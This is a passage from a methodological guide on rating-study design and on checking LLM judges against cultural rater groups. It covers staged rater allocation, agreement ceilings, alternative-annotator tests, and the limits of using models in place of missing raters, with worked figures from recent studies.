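If 20 people in each country rate all 200 emails, each person works for five hours. The company could instead recruit 80 people per country and give each a random 50 of the emails, so that every email still gets 20 ratings from each group. The study remains crossed, because all the groups rate the same emails. The variance formula now divides the rater variance by 80 people instead of 20, and still divides the residual variance by 4,000 ratings.

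| | 20 people per group | 80 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Emails per person | 200 | 50 |
| Time per person | 5 hours | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Total time | 800 hours | 800 hours |
| Pay at $15 an hour | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Standard error of a group's average | 5.0 points | 3.1 points |
| Smallest detectable difference, one planned comparison | 18 points | 9 points |
| Smallest detectable difference, all 28 pairs of groups | 25 points | 13 points |

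The last row is higher because testing 28 pairs makes a false positive more likely, so each test has to be stricter. The detectable differences are calculated assuming that the item part cancels out. If none of it cancelled out, they would be 20 and 12 points for one planned comparison.

The version with 80 people per group is better wherever a team can find that many. Its raters are also less likely to tire than people who rate for five hours. But the company must recruit and screen 640 people instead of 160, and it has fewer answers from each person to check for carelessness. It should also expect to lose some raters. If 15% fail the quality checks, as in the smaller DICES set, it needs 24 recruits per group to keep 20, which raises the pay in the first version to $14,400. Platform fees, translation and the pilot are extra.

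Data from D3CODE suggest that 20 people per group are often too few. The variance between raters was 0.41 after accounting for zones, and the residual variance was 1.11. With these values, the smallest difference between two groups that a study could reliably detect with 20 people per group, each rating 200 texts, is 0.57 points. The largest difference between any two zones was 0.49. With 80 people per group, each rating 50 texts, the smallest difference it could reliably detect falls to 0.29, just enough to detect the 0.30-point gap between the African-Islamic zone and English-speaking countries.

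Neither version gives much information about a single email. With 20 ratings from each of two groups, the groups would have to differ by about 44 points on that email for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Sending more raters to disputed items

The company needs fewer than twenty ratings for an email that almost everyone accepts, and more than twenty for one that divides people. With a staged design, it can first collect a few ratings for every item, then spend the rest of the budget on more ratings for the items that raters disagree about.

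In the plan above, each group provides 4,000 ratings. The company could first collect eight ratings per email from each group, which uses 1,600, and call an email disputed if between two and six of the eight raters find it rude. If 60 emails are disputed, the remaining 2,400 ratings add 40 to each, for a total of 48. The smallest detectable difference between two groups falls from 44 points to 29 on emails where both groups reach 48 ratings.

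The rule sends extra raters to 93% of the emails on which opinion is evenly split. It also sends them to 19% of the emails that only a tenth of the group finds rude, which wastes some money but does no harm. The company should apply the rule separately in each group. If all eight South Koreans call an email rude and all eight Americans accept it, the two groups clearly differ, and neither needs many more ratings. A rule based on pooled votes would class this email as evenly split.

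Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, measured how quickly extra ratings lose their value. They used three collections of dialogues in which people had labelled the emotion in each line, and predicted one person's label from other people's labels for the same line. The second extra label improved the prediction only 32–38% as much as the first. If gains always shrink in this way, the best policy is to keep sending the next rater to the item with the largest expected gain, though in practice the gains have to be estimated. In a related test, which predicted reactions to the following line of dialogue, this policy beat an even spread of raters in two of the collections but not in the third.

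Running a first stage with people from every group is a safer way to find disputed items than predicting them from their text. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found a moderate correlation between predicted and actual disagreement, but the models often underestimated disagreement on items where raters took opposing sides. Those are the most important items to find in a study of culture.

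Staging has two side effects. First, if eight people happen to agree on an email, it gets no further ratings, so the second stage corrects chance disagreement but not chance agreement. The team can avoid this bias in its group averages by calculating them from the first stage alone. Second, raters may change their standards when the mix of items changes, a risk that *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) describes for studies that gradually concentrate on the best models. Someone who sees only disputed emails may start to find the milder ones acceptable. Using new raters in the second stage and mixing in some clear cases would reduce this risk.

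Some methods save money by doing the reverse. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) predict which ratings will disagree with the majority and cancel them before they are collected. On street images, this removed 35% of the repeated ratings and kept more than 99.9% of the majority labels. This is sensible for deciding whether an object is a pedestrian, but in a study of culture, the system could learn that raters from a smaller group often disagree and stop collecting their ratings.

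## Comparing the model's judgements with each group of raters

Once the company has its ratings, it can compare the model judge with each of its eight groups. It should work in this order, because each result affects how to read the next:

1. Measure how well the raters within each group agree with one another.
2. Measure how well the groups agree with each other, by comparing their average ratings of the same items.
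3. Compare the judge with each group separately.
4. Find the direction and size of the judge's errors in each group, such as whether it rates emails as more polite than South Korean managers do, and by how much.

A team that skips the first step can't tell a poor judge from a divided group. If it skips the second, it may combine opposite opinions into a reference rating that no rater gave. For example, if South Koreans rate an email 1 out of 5 and Americans rate it 5, a judge that answers 3 matches the average of the two groups but is two points away from every rater.

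### How agreement within a group limits the judge

Suppose that 70% of South Korean managers would call each email in a set rude. Two managers picked at random would agree on 58% of the emails (0.7² + 0.3²). A judge that always gave the majority's answer would agree with a random manager on 70%, the highest rate possible for a judge that gives one label per email. A judge can therefore agree with managers more often than they agree with each other, but a team that required 80% agreement with individual managers would reject even a judge that always gave the majority's answer.

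For scores, the limit depends on the reliability of the group's average, which is the share of its variance that reflects how the group sees the items rather than who happened to rate them. If a single rater has a reliability of r, the average of K raters has a reliability of Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r). The highest correlation to expect between a judge and that average is the square root of the average's reliability. With r = 0.33, four raters give a reliability of 0.66 and a limit of 0.81, while 20 raters raise the limit to 0.95. A low limit can therefore come from a small panel as well as from a divided group.

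### Judges that avoid low scores

In *Jury Duty*, Lee and colleagues present Voir Dire, a set of 626 images. Half show American food, people and buildings, and half show their Chinese counterparts. Each image comes with a question that people in the two countries may answer differently. For instance, many Americans associate convenience-store food with low quality, while many people in China associate it with fresh, reliable meals.

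The five American raters agreed closely with one another (an alpha of 0.86), as did the five Chinese raters (0.74). By the formula above, the reliability of the two groups' averages is about 0.97 and 0.93, so inconsistency within the groups cannot explain the correlation of −0.12 between their averages. Given that correlation, a judge that gives one score per image cannot correlate above √((1 − 0.12)/2), or about 0.66, with both groups at once. The averages also differed by 1.77 points on a five-point scale, and by 2.89 points for Chinese food.

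The overall correlation is negative because Americans rated the American images 2.20 points higher than the Chinese ones, while Chinese raters rated the American images 0.85 points lower than the Chinese ones. Among images of one category from one country, such as Chinese food, the two groups' ratings were positively correlated, at between 0.04 and 0.39.

Six models then rated every image under ten different prompts. The table shows how far their ratings were from each group's, on average.

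| Images | Distance from American raters | Distance from Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |
| All | 1.37 | 1.03 |

Much of the pattern in the last row, which suggests that the models have Chinese tastes, comes from how they used the scale. Only 6–16% of each model's ratings were a 1 or a 2. The American raters averaged 2 or lower on 213 images, and on those the models gave a 1 or a 2 only 10–24% of the time. Their average for Chinese images was 3.84.

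The choice of images determined which group the models appeared to favour. Both groups gave high ratings to 227 images and low ratings to 39. The other 360 were contested, and Lee and colleagues had selected such images to split the groups. A judge that always answered 4 would appear to agree with the Chinese raters on an image that they rate 4 and Americans rate 2, and with the Americans on an image with the opposite ratings. The paper acknowledges that which group the models appear to favour depends on which group rates this collection more leniently.

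The researchers argue that a cultural lean remains after allowing for the missing low scores. When they told the models to answer as a typical American, five of the six still rated Chinese images more like the Chinese group. However, even the most effective American prompts raised the share of low scores on the 213 images to only 22–27%, so reluctance to give low scores may also explain part of the remaining lean. When shown five example ratings, one for each point on the scale, the models gave more 5s but no more 1s or 2s.

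The best weighted kappa between a model and either group was 0.27, while kappa between the two groups was below zero. Without separate figures for each group, a company could make the true but misleading claim that its judge agreed with people better than people agreed with each other, when the judge had only agreed with one group.

All ten raters were between 24 and 30, came from university networks and knew both cultures well, so the two groups were probably more alike than the general populations of their countries. The study used generated images, but a check with 60 real photographs found a similar pattern, with a weaker lean towards the Chinese raters. The study covers only two countries, so it cannot show how these judges would compare with raters elsewhere.

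### Judges that rank well but score too high

*Toward Cultural Alignment* compares how five model judges and 19 members of five African communities scored 199 four-picture stories about everyday life with diabetes. Each community scored, from 0 to 100, about 40 stories set in its own culture, and the judges used the same scoring guide. Each ceiling in the table is the square root of the published reliability of that community's average score.

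| Community | Raters | Average human score | Ceiling | Judges' correlations | Judges' average errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | 6 | 65.6 | 0.95 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa | 3 | 57.4 | 0.96 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu | 4 | 76.2 | 0.93 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana | 4 | 24.5 | 0.81 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |
| AmaXhosa | 2 | 62.8 | 0.88 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |

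The judges came close to the ceiling for Luo stories and fell far below it for Xichangana and AmaXhosa ones, so disagreement among the raters does not explain the weak results.

None of the AmaXhosa correlations was statistically significant after correction for 25 tests, but this does not show that the judges were useless there. With 40 stories, a correlation had to exceed about 0.47 to be significant. The highest, 0.40, has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.10 to 0.63. The judges did clearly worse on AmaXhosa stories than on Luo stories, where even the lowest correlation has an interval from 0.68 to 0.90.

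GPT-5.5 rated the five communities' stories as about equally good on average. Its average score for each community, calculated by adding its average error to the average human score, is between 60 and 63, while the human averages range from 24.5 to 76.2. Correlations cannot show this problem, and GPT-5.5 could still tell better Luo stories from worse ones. Its error averaged over the communities is only +4 because positive and negative errors partly cancel, such as +36 for Xichangana and −15 for Kikuyu.

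Because the design is nested, the study cannot separate the strictness of the Xichangana raters from the quality of the stories they rated. Their comments do point to real faults, however. The stories were in Portuguese, and one rater found the grammar typical of Brazil rather than Mozambique. Another objected to a character wearing a hat in a hospital, which is disrespectful in Mozambique.

A model judge's ratings can be consistent across repeated runs and still differ from people's, so the two need to be compared directly. When one judge marked culturally relevant passages three times, its runs agreed with each other (an average F1 of 0.78) far more than two people did (0.42). But the judges' passages matched the people's with an F1 of only 0.22, even when partial overlaps counted.

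### Errors that judges miss

A single score does not show whether the judge noticed the same faults as the raters. For *JuICE*, 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh helped mark 7,470 cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 model responses. Researchers then asked other model judges to find the errors.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an F1 of 0.51. It found 55% of the errors (its recall), and 46% of the passages it marked were errors (its precision). A partial overlap with the marked passage counted as a match. The table shows the six best judges' recall for each kind of error.

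| Kind of error | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language mistake | Calling soy milk *kacang kedelai*, which means soybeans | 36–72% |
| False fact | Naming a degree that an Indonesian university doesn't offer | 38–69% |
| Wrong association | Treating the smell of jasmine as peaceful in Indonesia | 25–55% |
| Too broad or too narrow | Saying Indonesians expect modest dress only at religious sites | 28–47% |
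| Missing context | Giving a football fan in a Seoul sports bar a soda instead of a beer | 19–31% |

Judges may find missing context hardest because the text contains nothing false, so a reader has to know what should have been there. The categories are approximate, since a model assigned most of them and people agreed only moderately on a sample (kappa 0.59).

Telling a model what kinds of error to look for helped a little. Giving Gemma 4 31B definitions and examples of each kind raised its recall from 34% to 39% but lowered its precision from 60% to 52%. Giving it examples of only obvious language mistakes and false facts lowered its recall for most of the subtler kinds of error.

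The scores also depend on how the researchers decided what counted as an error. Two native speakers and two models first marked errors in each response. Each native speaker then checked the errors the other had found, and both checked the errors the models had found. An error stayed in the dataset only if everyone who checked it agreed.

Suppose 60% of native speakers would object to a passage. The passage has a 60% chance of staying in the set if a person marks it, but only a 36% chance (0.6²) if a model marks it, because both people must then agree. If 95% would object, the chances are 95% and 90%. The rule therefore keeps clear errors and drops many on which native speakers differ. Marking a dropped passage counts as a false alarm, even if most people in the country would agree with the judge. The judge's recall, however, probably looks better than it would on a set that included the disputed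 errors.

Most of the candidate errors also came from models. In the first stage, people marked an average of 2.3 errors per response, and the two models together marked 8.1. People confirmed errors that the models had marked more often than errors that other people had marked, perhaps because many of the models' were plain language mistakes, or because a ready-made explanation persuaded them. On the errors that people had found themselves, the judges' best recall was 48% and their best F1 was 0.26. The F1 understates their performance, because a real error that only the models had marked counts as a false alarm when a judge finds it. Recall is a better measure of how many of the errors people notice unaided are missed by the judges.

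A second task was to judge whether a sentence contained an error. Claude Opus 4.7 found only 24% of the sentences with errors, but it was still right 85% of the time because most sentences had no errors.

Each country's raters read different responses, so the results do not show which culture the judges understand best. The Bengali responses also contain 1,734 errors and the American ones 661, so any figure that pools all the errors gives Bengali more than twice as much weight as American.

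### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

None of these figures says how good is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the question into a comparison with people: does the judge represent a group at least as well as one of its own members does? The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one rater, for example the first of three South Korean managers.
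2. For each email, calculate how many of the remaining managers agree with the judge and how many agree with the manager left out.
3. Count the share of emails on which the judge does at least as well as that manager, and the share on which the manager does at least as well as the judge. A tie counts for both.
4. Subtract a margin from the manager's share, because human ratings cost more. The judge beats the manager if its own share is significantly higher than what remains.
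5. Repeat this for every manager and correct for the number of tests.
6. Approve the judge if it beats at least half of the managers.

Suppose the judge is closer to the other managers on 18 of 100 emails, the manager left out is closer on 12, and they tie on 70. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 88% and the manager's is 82%. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the judge's share has to be significantly above 72%, and it is (p = 0.002).

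The choice of margin can decide the result. Calderon and colleagues suggest 10 points for crowdworkers, 15 for trained raters and 20 for experts. If the counts in the example were reversed, so that the manager did better than the judge, the judge would still win with a 20-point margin but not with a 10-point one. In a study of culture, varying the margin by type of rater could mean accepting larger errors for communities whose members are hard to recruit. It is fairer to use the same margin for every group and to choose it before seeing the results.

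Calderon and colleagues also advise testing each domain separately while correcting for all the comparisons together. The same approach suits cultural groups, because a combined result can hide a failure in one group. Suppose a team has seven South Korean and three Nigerian raters and compares each with the others from the same country. If the judge beats six of the South Koreans and none of the Nigerians, it passes overall, having beaten 60% of the raters. Testing the groups separately shows that it passes for the South Koreans, with 86%, but fails for the Nigerians, with 0%.

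Comparing each rater with everyone else in the pool can hide the failure completely. Suppose seven South Korean raters call a set of emails rude, three Nigerian raters call them acceptable, and the judge always gives the South Koreans' answer. When the team leaves out a Nigerian, the judge agrees with seven of the other nine raters and the Nigerian agrees with only two. When it leaves out a South Korean, the judge ties with that person, and the margin turns the tie into a win. The judge can then beat all ten raters, including the three Nigerians, whose answers it never matched.

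### When raters have rated different items

The first test compares the judge with one identified person at a time and needs about 30 items from each. Many crowdworkers rate fewer, and many datasets do not record who gave which rating. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, therefore compare panels of ratings instead of individual people:

1. Draw a random sample of the items, in which an item can appear more than once.
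2. Draw three human ratings for each item and calculate Krippendorff's alpha.
3. Replace one of the three ratings with the judge's and calculate alpha again.
4. Add a margin to the second alpha, equal to 10% of the gap between the first alpha and 1.
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The judge passes if the second alpha plus the margin is higher than the first alpha in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

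In simulations with known correct answers and 200 items, 98% of the judges that were more accurate than the human raters passed the test, compared with fewer than 5% of the less accurate ones. On real images of objects with known labels, eight of the nine judges that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 others did. But both checks used questions of fact. Across 20 datasets of many kinds, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases with a standard step-by-step reasoning prompt.

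### Does low agreement make the second test easier to pass?

The margin grows as human agreement falls, from 0.02 at an alpha of 0.80 to 0.08 at an alpha of 0.20.

A calculation shows how much this lowers the standard. Three ratings form three pairs, and after the replacement two of those pairs include the judge. If agreement is R between people and S between a person and the judge, the second alpha is roughly (R + 2S)/3, provided the judge uses each label about as often as people do. With the margin of 0.1 × (1 − R), the judge passes on average if S is above 1.15R − 0.15.

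| Agreement among people (R) | Margin | Agreement the judge needs (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | Below zero |

By this formula, a judge answering at random could pass when human agreement is below about 0.13. The real test is somewhat stricter, because the judge has to clear the margin in nearly every repetition. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, random judges began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2.

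That minimum does not protect a study that mixes cultures. Suppose two groups of equal size each have an alpha of 0.7, but their judgements are unrelated to each other. Two raters drawn from the mixed pool come from the same group half the time, so pooled agreement is about 0.35, well above the minimum. A judge that agrees with the first group at 0.6 and the second at 0.1 averages 0.35. It would pass in the mixed pool, where it needs only about 0.25, but fail in each group alone, where it needs 0.66.

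Omar and colleagues also simulated a larger and a smaller group with different views. Judges that followed the larger group usually passed, while those that followed the smaller one rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. They recommend running the test within each group if the judge is supposed to represent all of them, which requires at least three ratings per item from each group. They also offer a stricter version of the test that rejects judges that raise agreement too much, because they make opinion look more uniform than it is.

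Low agreement usually has the opposite effect on the first test. The test's margin is fixed, and inconsistent raters make it harder to show that the judge is better than any of them. But a judge can still pass by beating poor raters, so both tests are hard to interpret without knowing how much the human raters agree with each other.

### What to report for each group

A report should give the same statistics for every group the judge will serve, including groups with no raters. The table shows invented results for 200 emails, with politeness scored from 1 to 5.

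| | South Korea | United States | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 20 managers | 20 managers | None |
| Agreement within the group (alpha) | 0.55 | 0.60 | Unknown |
| Correlation between the two groups' averages | 0.40 | 0.40 | Unknown |
| Judge's correlation with the group's average (95% interval) | 0.62 (0.53 to 0.70) | 0.81 (0.76 to 0.85) | Unknown |
| Judge's average error | 0.7 points too high | 0.1 points too high | Unknown |
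| Rude emails that the judge missed | 31 of 60 | 6 of 40 | Unknown |
| Replacement test within the group | Failed | Passed | Not run |

The report should also describe how the team found the raters, how many it excluded from each group, which languages the raters used and what margin the test allowed. If the items were not a random sample of real requests, the report should explain how the team chose them, since a collection like Voir Dire can determine which group a judge appears to favour.

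Based on these results, the company could use the judge for emails to American managers. In South Korea, lowering every score by 0.7 points would remove the average error but leave the correlation at 0.62, so the judge would still fail to separate many polite emails from rude ones. The company has no evidence about Nigeria, and averaging the other two columns would not provide any.

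## Using models in place of missing raters

A company with no Nigerian raters could ask a language model how Nigerian managers would judge its emails. The model has never been a Nigerian manager, but Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fallback to Frontline* that this matters less than it seems if the company wants to know what share of the managers would object. A single Nigerian manager knows their own opinion but can only guess how many others agree.

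### Estimating the share who would object

Amin and colleagues call this task perspective-taking. They asked models questions such as "What percentage of women would find this comment toxic?" The correct answer is the share who would call it toxic if every woman in the group gave her own opinion. A model's figure, another person's guess and the average of a few women's own answers are all estimates of this share, so their errors can be compared.

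The error has three sources. Suppose that 70% of Nigerian managers would call an email rude:

- **Bias** is the average gap between the estimates and the truth. If a model's answers average 60%, its bias is −10 percentage points.
- **Variance** is how widely single estimates scatter around their own average.
- **Correlation** is how far different estimates err in the same direction on the same item. Averaging does not remove errors that the estimates share.

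The expected squared error of an average of k estimates is

bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Here V is the variance of one estimate and γ is the correlation between the errors. Only the last term shrinks as k grows.

If managers are picked at random and asked for their own opinions, the sample is unbiased and their errors are unrelated, so the expected squared error is just V/k. But V is large, because each manager's yes or no amounts to an estimate of 100% or 0%. If p is the true share, V is p(1 − p), here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A model therefore beats one group member if its squared bias plus its variance is below p(1 − p). The table gives the typical error of a human sample, which is the square root of the expected squared error.

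| Managers sampled | Typical error when 70% object |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46 points |
| 3 | 26 points |
| 5 | 20 points |
| 20 | 10 points |

A model with a bias of −10 points and answers that scatter by 5 points has a typical error of √(0.01 + 0.0025), or 11 points. On this email, it would be as accurate as a sample of 17 managers. On an email that 95% of managers find rude, V is 0.0475, so the same model would be only as accurate as a sample of about four. Models therefore have the largest advantage over small samples when opinion is divided.

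### One estimate against three to five people

To measure these errors, Amin and colleagues used 120 online comments that people in the United States had rated for toxicity. On average, about 55 women and 54 men gave their own opinion of each comment. For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels.

The models also estimated the share more accurately than people given the same task. These people tended to underestimate how many members of a group would object, and they were less accurate about groups they did not belong to. Amin and colleagues suggest that two biases reinforce each other. A man estimating women's reactions might know mostly tolerant women, which lowers his estimate by 10 points, and also judge by his own tolerance, which lowers it by another 10. His squared error is then 0.04, twice the sum of the two squared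 biases. However, the extra error was larger when women estimated men's reactions than when men estimated women's, so the explanation needs more testing.

Matching three to five people is a low standard. The table shows that samples this small typically miss the true share by 20 points or more, and many of the validations described earlier used only two or three raters per country. If a model disagrees with the majority of three raters on a divisive email, its estimate may be closer to the group's opinion than their "gold label" is.

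A model's advantage on single emails can disappear in a group average. If three new managers rate each of 200 emails, their random errors mostly cancel out and the average over all emails is off by only about 2 points, but a model with a bias of −10 points on every email would still be off by 10.

The company also can't tell whether a model meets the condition for Nigerian managers, because calculating the bias requires their answers. Amin and colleagues could calculate it only because they had dozens of people's opinions on each comment. Answers from a few dozen Nigerian managers would let the company estimate the bias and then apply a statistical correction to the model's ratings.

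### From American gender groups to other cultures

The human comparison group consisted of women, men and non-binary people in the United States. Models have probably seen far more text by and about American women than about Nigerian managers. Amin and colleagues say the method is limited for rare and highly specific groups, and they warn against extending their conclusion to cultural values without new tests.

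They examined narrower groups in the smaller DICES set, whose raters were all American. In all 16 models they tested, the error grew as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women to college-educated Black and Latino women. Some of this growth may come from the reference figures, because narrower groups have fewer raters, so one strict person can shift their average. But for several models the error fell when the group narrowed from Generation Z to its men, and then to those men without education beyond high school. The size of a group therefore does not reliably predict how well a model can estimate its views.

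A model can estimate each group's views with low error and still miss how the groups differ. If 60% of women and 54% of men object to a comment, a model that answers 57% for both is only 3 points off for each group but shows no difference between them. Amin and colleagues therefore tested whether the estimated differences between groups correlated with the real ones across comments. For women and men, the best model reached a correlation of 0.34 and people estimating their own group's views reached 0.27, but the difference was not significant. For men and non-binary people, the human estimators reached 0.31, while three of the models scored between 0.05 and 0.08. The same problem could affect a company that uses a model to compare countries, because it needs accurate estimates of the differences between them.

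The target was also a single share: the percentage of a group that chose either of the two toxic levels on a five-level scale from "very healthy" to "very toxic". A share of 50% could mean that half the group found a comment very toxic and half found it very healthy, or that everyone was near the middle. The experiment did not test the harder task of estimating the full spread of opinion.

Reasoning before answering made some models' estimates worse, because they began to apply a definition of toxicity instead of predicting how people would react. For a comment that included the phrase "men are trash", Qwen3 32B reasoned that the comment did not target non-binary people and estimated that 42% of them would call it toxic, when 89% actually did. Reasoning improved the estimates from Qwen3 8B, which had been too high without it.

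### Predicting the verdicts of four cultural quadrants

Saakyan and colleagues tested whether models could replace raters from different cultures, with less encouraging results. They used 7,119 items from DICES-990, CREHate and D3CODE, and set aside about a fifth for testing. Each model predicted whether most raters in each quadrant of the Inglehart-Welzel map would find an item unsafe. They trained two small models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma 3 4B, on part of the human ratings, and prompted two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to answer as raters from each quadrant.

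They compared the models with a rule that always answers "unsafe". The rule's recall is 1 and its precision is p, the share of items that are unsafe, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). All four models beat the rule on DICES-990 and CREHate, which cover two and three quadrants respectively. They did not reliably beat it on D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets that covers all four quadrants. There, they did no better than the rule, or worse, on the secular, survival quadrant and the traditional, self-expression quadrant. Persona prompts like those given to Gemini and GPT-5 Nano also had only a limited effect in Voir Dire.

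A model that fails to beat this rule may still have learned something, because F1 does not count correctly recognised safe items. Suppose 80 of 100 texts are unsafe. A model that finds 68 of the 80 and wrongly flags 5 of the 20 safe ones has an F1 of 0.89, the same as the rule, but it also recognises 15 safe texts, while the rule recognises none. The human verdicts also contain errors, since some rest on only three votes. The experiment therefore shows only that these four small models cannot be trusted to replace the raters, and stronger ones might do better.

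The two studies are compatible, because they set different tests:

- **A share or a verdict.** If 55% of a group objects and a model estimates 45%, its error is as small as that of a typical sample of 25 people. But it still gets the majority verdict wrong.
- **One person or a fixed rule.** If 70% of a group objects to every text, always answering "unsafe" gives the right majority verdict every time. A randomly chosen member gives it only 70% of the time, so a model can beat the person and lose to the rule.
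- **Familiar or mixed groups.** American women are a well-documented group in one country. A quadrant can combine very different countries.

A direct test would be to have large models estimate the share of raters in each country who object, then compare the models' errors with those of small local samples. Until someone runs it, the result for American women is weak evidence of how accurate a model would be for Nigerian managers.

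### Using models to decide what people should rate

Saakyan and colleagues had more success when they used models only to identify culturally sensitive items for people to rate, not to predict each quadrant's verdict. They took all 485 culturally sensitive texts from D3CODE and a random 485 that every quadrant had judged safe. They trained the same two small models on about two-thirds of these texts.

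On the test texts, Gemma reached an F1 of 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71. Always answering "sensitive" would score 0.67, so the gains were modest. Only Gemma's was statistically significant. Both models were better at separating texts that all quadrants found unsafe from texts they all found safe.

Even a modest gain can save raters' time. A model that finds 72% of the sensitive texts and wrongly flags 28% of the others would have an F1 of 0.72 on the balanced test. In a collection of 1,000 texts with 100 sensitive ones, it would flag 324 texts, including 72 of the sensitive ones. A random selection of 324 texts would include about 32 sensitive ones. The 676 unflagged texts would still contain 28 sensitive ones, so people should also rate a random sample of those. The savings could be smaller in practice, because the collection would also contain texts that several quadrants find unsafe, which this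 test left out.

The method needs labelled data from the same source as the texts it will be used on. A model trained on D3CODE's social media comments may not recognise which work emails will divide South Korean and American managers. A general harm filter is a poor substitute, because models trained to separate safe texts from unsafe ones did not learn to find the culturally sensitive ones. The company would first need people from every group to rate a few hundred of its own emails. It could then train a model on those ratings and use it to choose which remaining emails to send to raters. If the company has no Nigerian raters, the model cannot learn what only Nigerians object to.

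### Thirty-two models are not 32 people

Asking many different models may not solve the problem of relying on one, because the models may share the same mistake. As more models are added, their average approaches whatever they have in common, not the view of Nigerian managers, as it would in a growing random sample of those managers.

If each model's estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points and the models' errors are unrelated, averaging the estimates of 32 models reduces the random error to 3.5 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces it only to 14 points, and adding more models hardly reduces it further. These figures exclude any bias.

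Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared 32 models with human raters on three language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each item, 100 people had chosen a label. The researchers compared the split of the models' labels with the split of the people's, then calculated how many randomly chosen people would have produced the same average error. The answer was between 2.3 and 3.75 people, depending on the task. It was about 1.5 in a check that used a different panel of 32 models and 1,000 comments rated for toxicity.

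The researchers project that adding more models of the same kind would barely help, since even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.4 to 4 people on the three language tasks. Replacing two of the most accurate models in a panel of five or seven with weaker ones that made different errors helped more, raising the panel's value by 11–33%. The researchers chose and tested these panels on the same items, so the gain may be smaller on new items. They also warn that their figures are not general rates for replacing people, and none of the tasks compared cultures.

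In the earlier experiment, a single model could stand in for three to five women, more than all 32 models together could on the toxicity check. The two tests used different comments and models, and they also asked the models different questions. When 60% of people call a comment toxic, nearly all the models may call it toxic too, so counting their votes would give an estimate close to 100%. A model asked to estimate the percentage can answer 60%. A team that uses models to estimate a group's opinion should therefore ask them for a percentage instead of counting their votes.

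Agreement among models can also give false confidence. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five model judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. For ratings of whether the language was acceptable, the correlation was 0.36 between two models, the same as between two people, but only 0.21 between a model and a person. The gap ranged from large in Bengali to almost nothing in Telugu.

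The next table shows how closely different panels matched the average of two human raters. The paper reports the results for models and for one other person as angles between sets of scores, and the cosine of each angle is the correlation. The last row follows from the formula for the reliability of a group's average.

| Compared with two human raters | Acceptable language | Hallucinations | Task quality |
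|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Five models | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Unlimited models (projected) | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| One other person | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Unlimited people (calculated) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Models do best on task quality, which depends on requirements that a rater can verify. Two models were enough to match one more person on this criterion. On the other two criteria, which the paper treats as subjective, even an unlimited panel of these models would fall slightly short of one person. More people would keep adding information about the group's view long after more models stopped adding any.

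Models do not always agree with each other. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six models judged whether replies were culturally sensitive. For prompts about violence and similar harms, their agreement was close to zero in all six languages tested (an alpha between −0.04 and 0.03). For advice on matters such as finance, alpha was at most 0.25. The study had no human ratings, so it cannot show which models were right. The researchers read one model's explanations and found that it sometimes took "culturally sensitive" to mean that a reply mentioned cultural details and sometimes that it avoided stereotypes. Averaging such judgements would mix answers to different questions, so a team should define the criterion more narrowly before adding models.

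### Groups with a claim to be asked

Even a perfectly accurate model might not be an acceptable substitute. A perfect forecast of an election does not make the election unnecessary, because voters have a right to decide the result. Similarly, when a company decides whether its assistant may joke about a religion, believers may have a claim to be asked, even if the company already knows what most of them will answer. Amin and colleagues accept this argument and write that in high-stakes decisions, or decisions about what is right, the direct participation of the people affected may matter more than statistical accuracy.

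Participants can also change the criteria for judging. In the workshops on AI-generated images, residents of Kerala helped decide what a good picture of a snake boat should show. A model that estimates how many residents would approve of a picture uses the criteria it is given, so researchers cannot learn from it that residents would consider those criteria wrong.

Amin and colleagues reply that they do not want to replace this participation. Models could make the routine estimates, which would leave people more time for decisions that need their knowledge or consent. Few people would claim a right to be consulted on whether each of 10,000 emails needs a greeting. Paying three crowdworkers to rate whether an email is acceptable also gives their community little say, so using human raters is not enough to make a decision legitimate.

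The reply is convincing for routine questions about groups whose views the model has already estimated accurately. It is weaker for groups that are hard to recruit, because a company has the strongest financial reason to replace these raters with a model but the fewest ratings to check the model against. A company that saves money by using a model in place of American raters should spend some of it on recruiting people from these groups, such as Nigerians.

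Until then, it can use a model's estimates to choose which emails Nigerian managers should see first. Its report should label these figures as a model's estimates and still list the number of Nigerian raters as zero. It should not say "Nigerian managers accept these emails", because no Nigerian managers have been asked.

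## Combining a few human ratings with many model ratings

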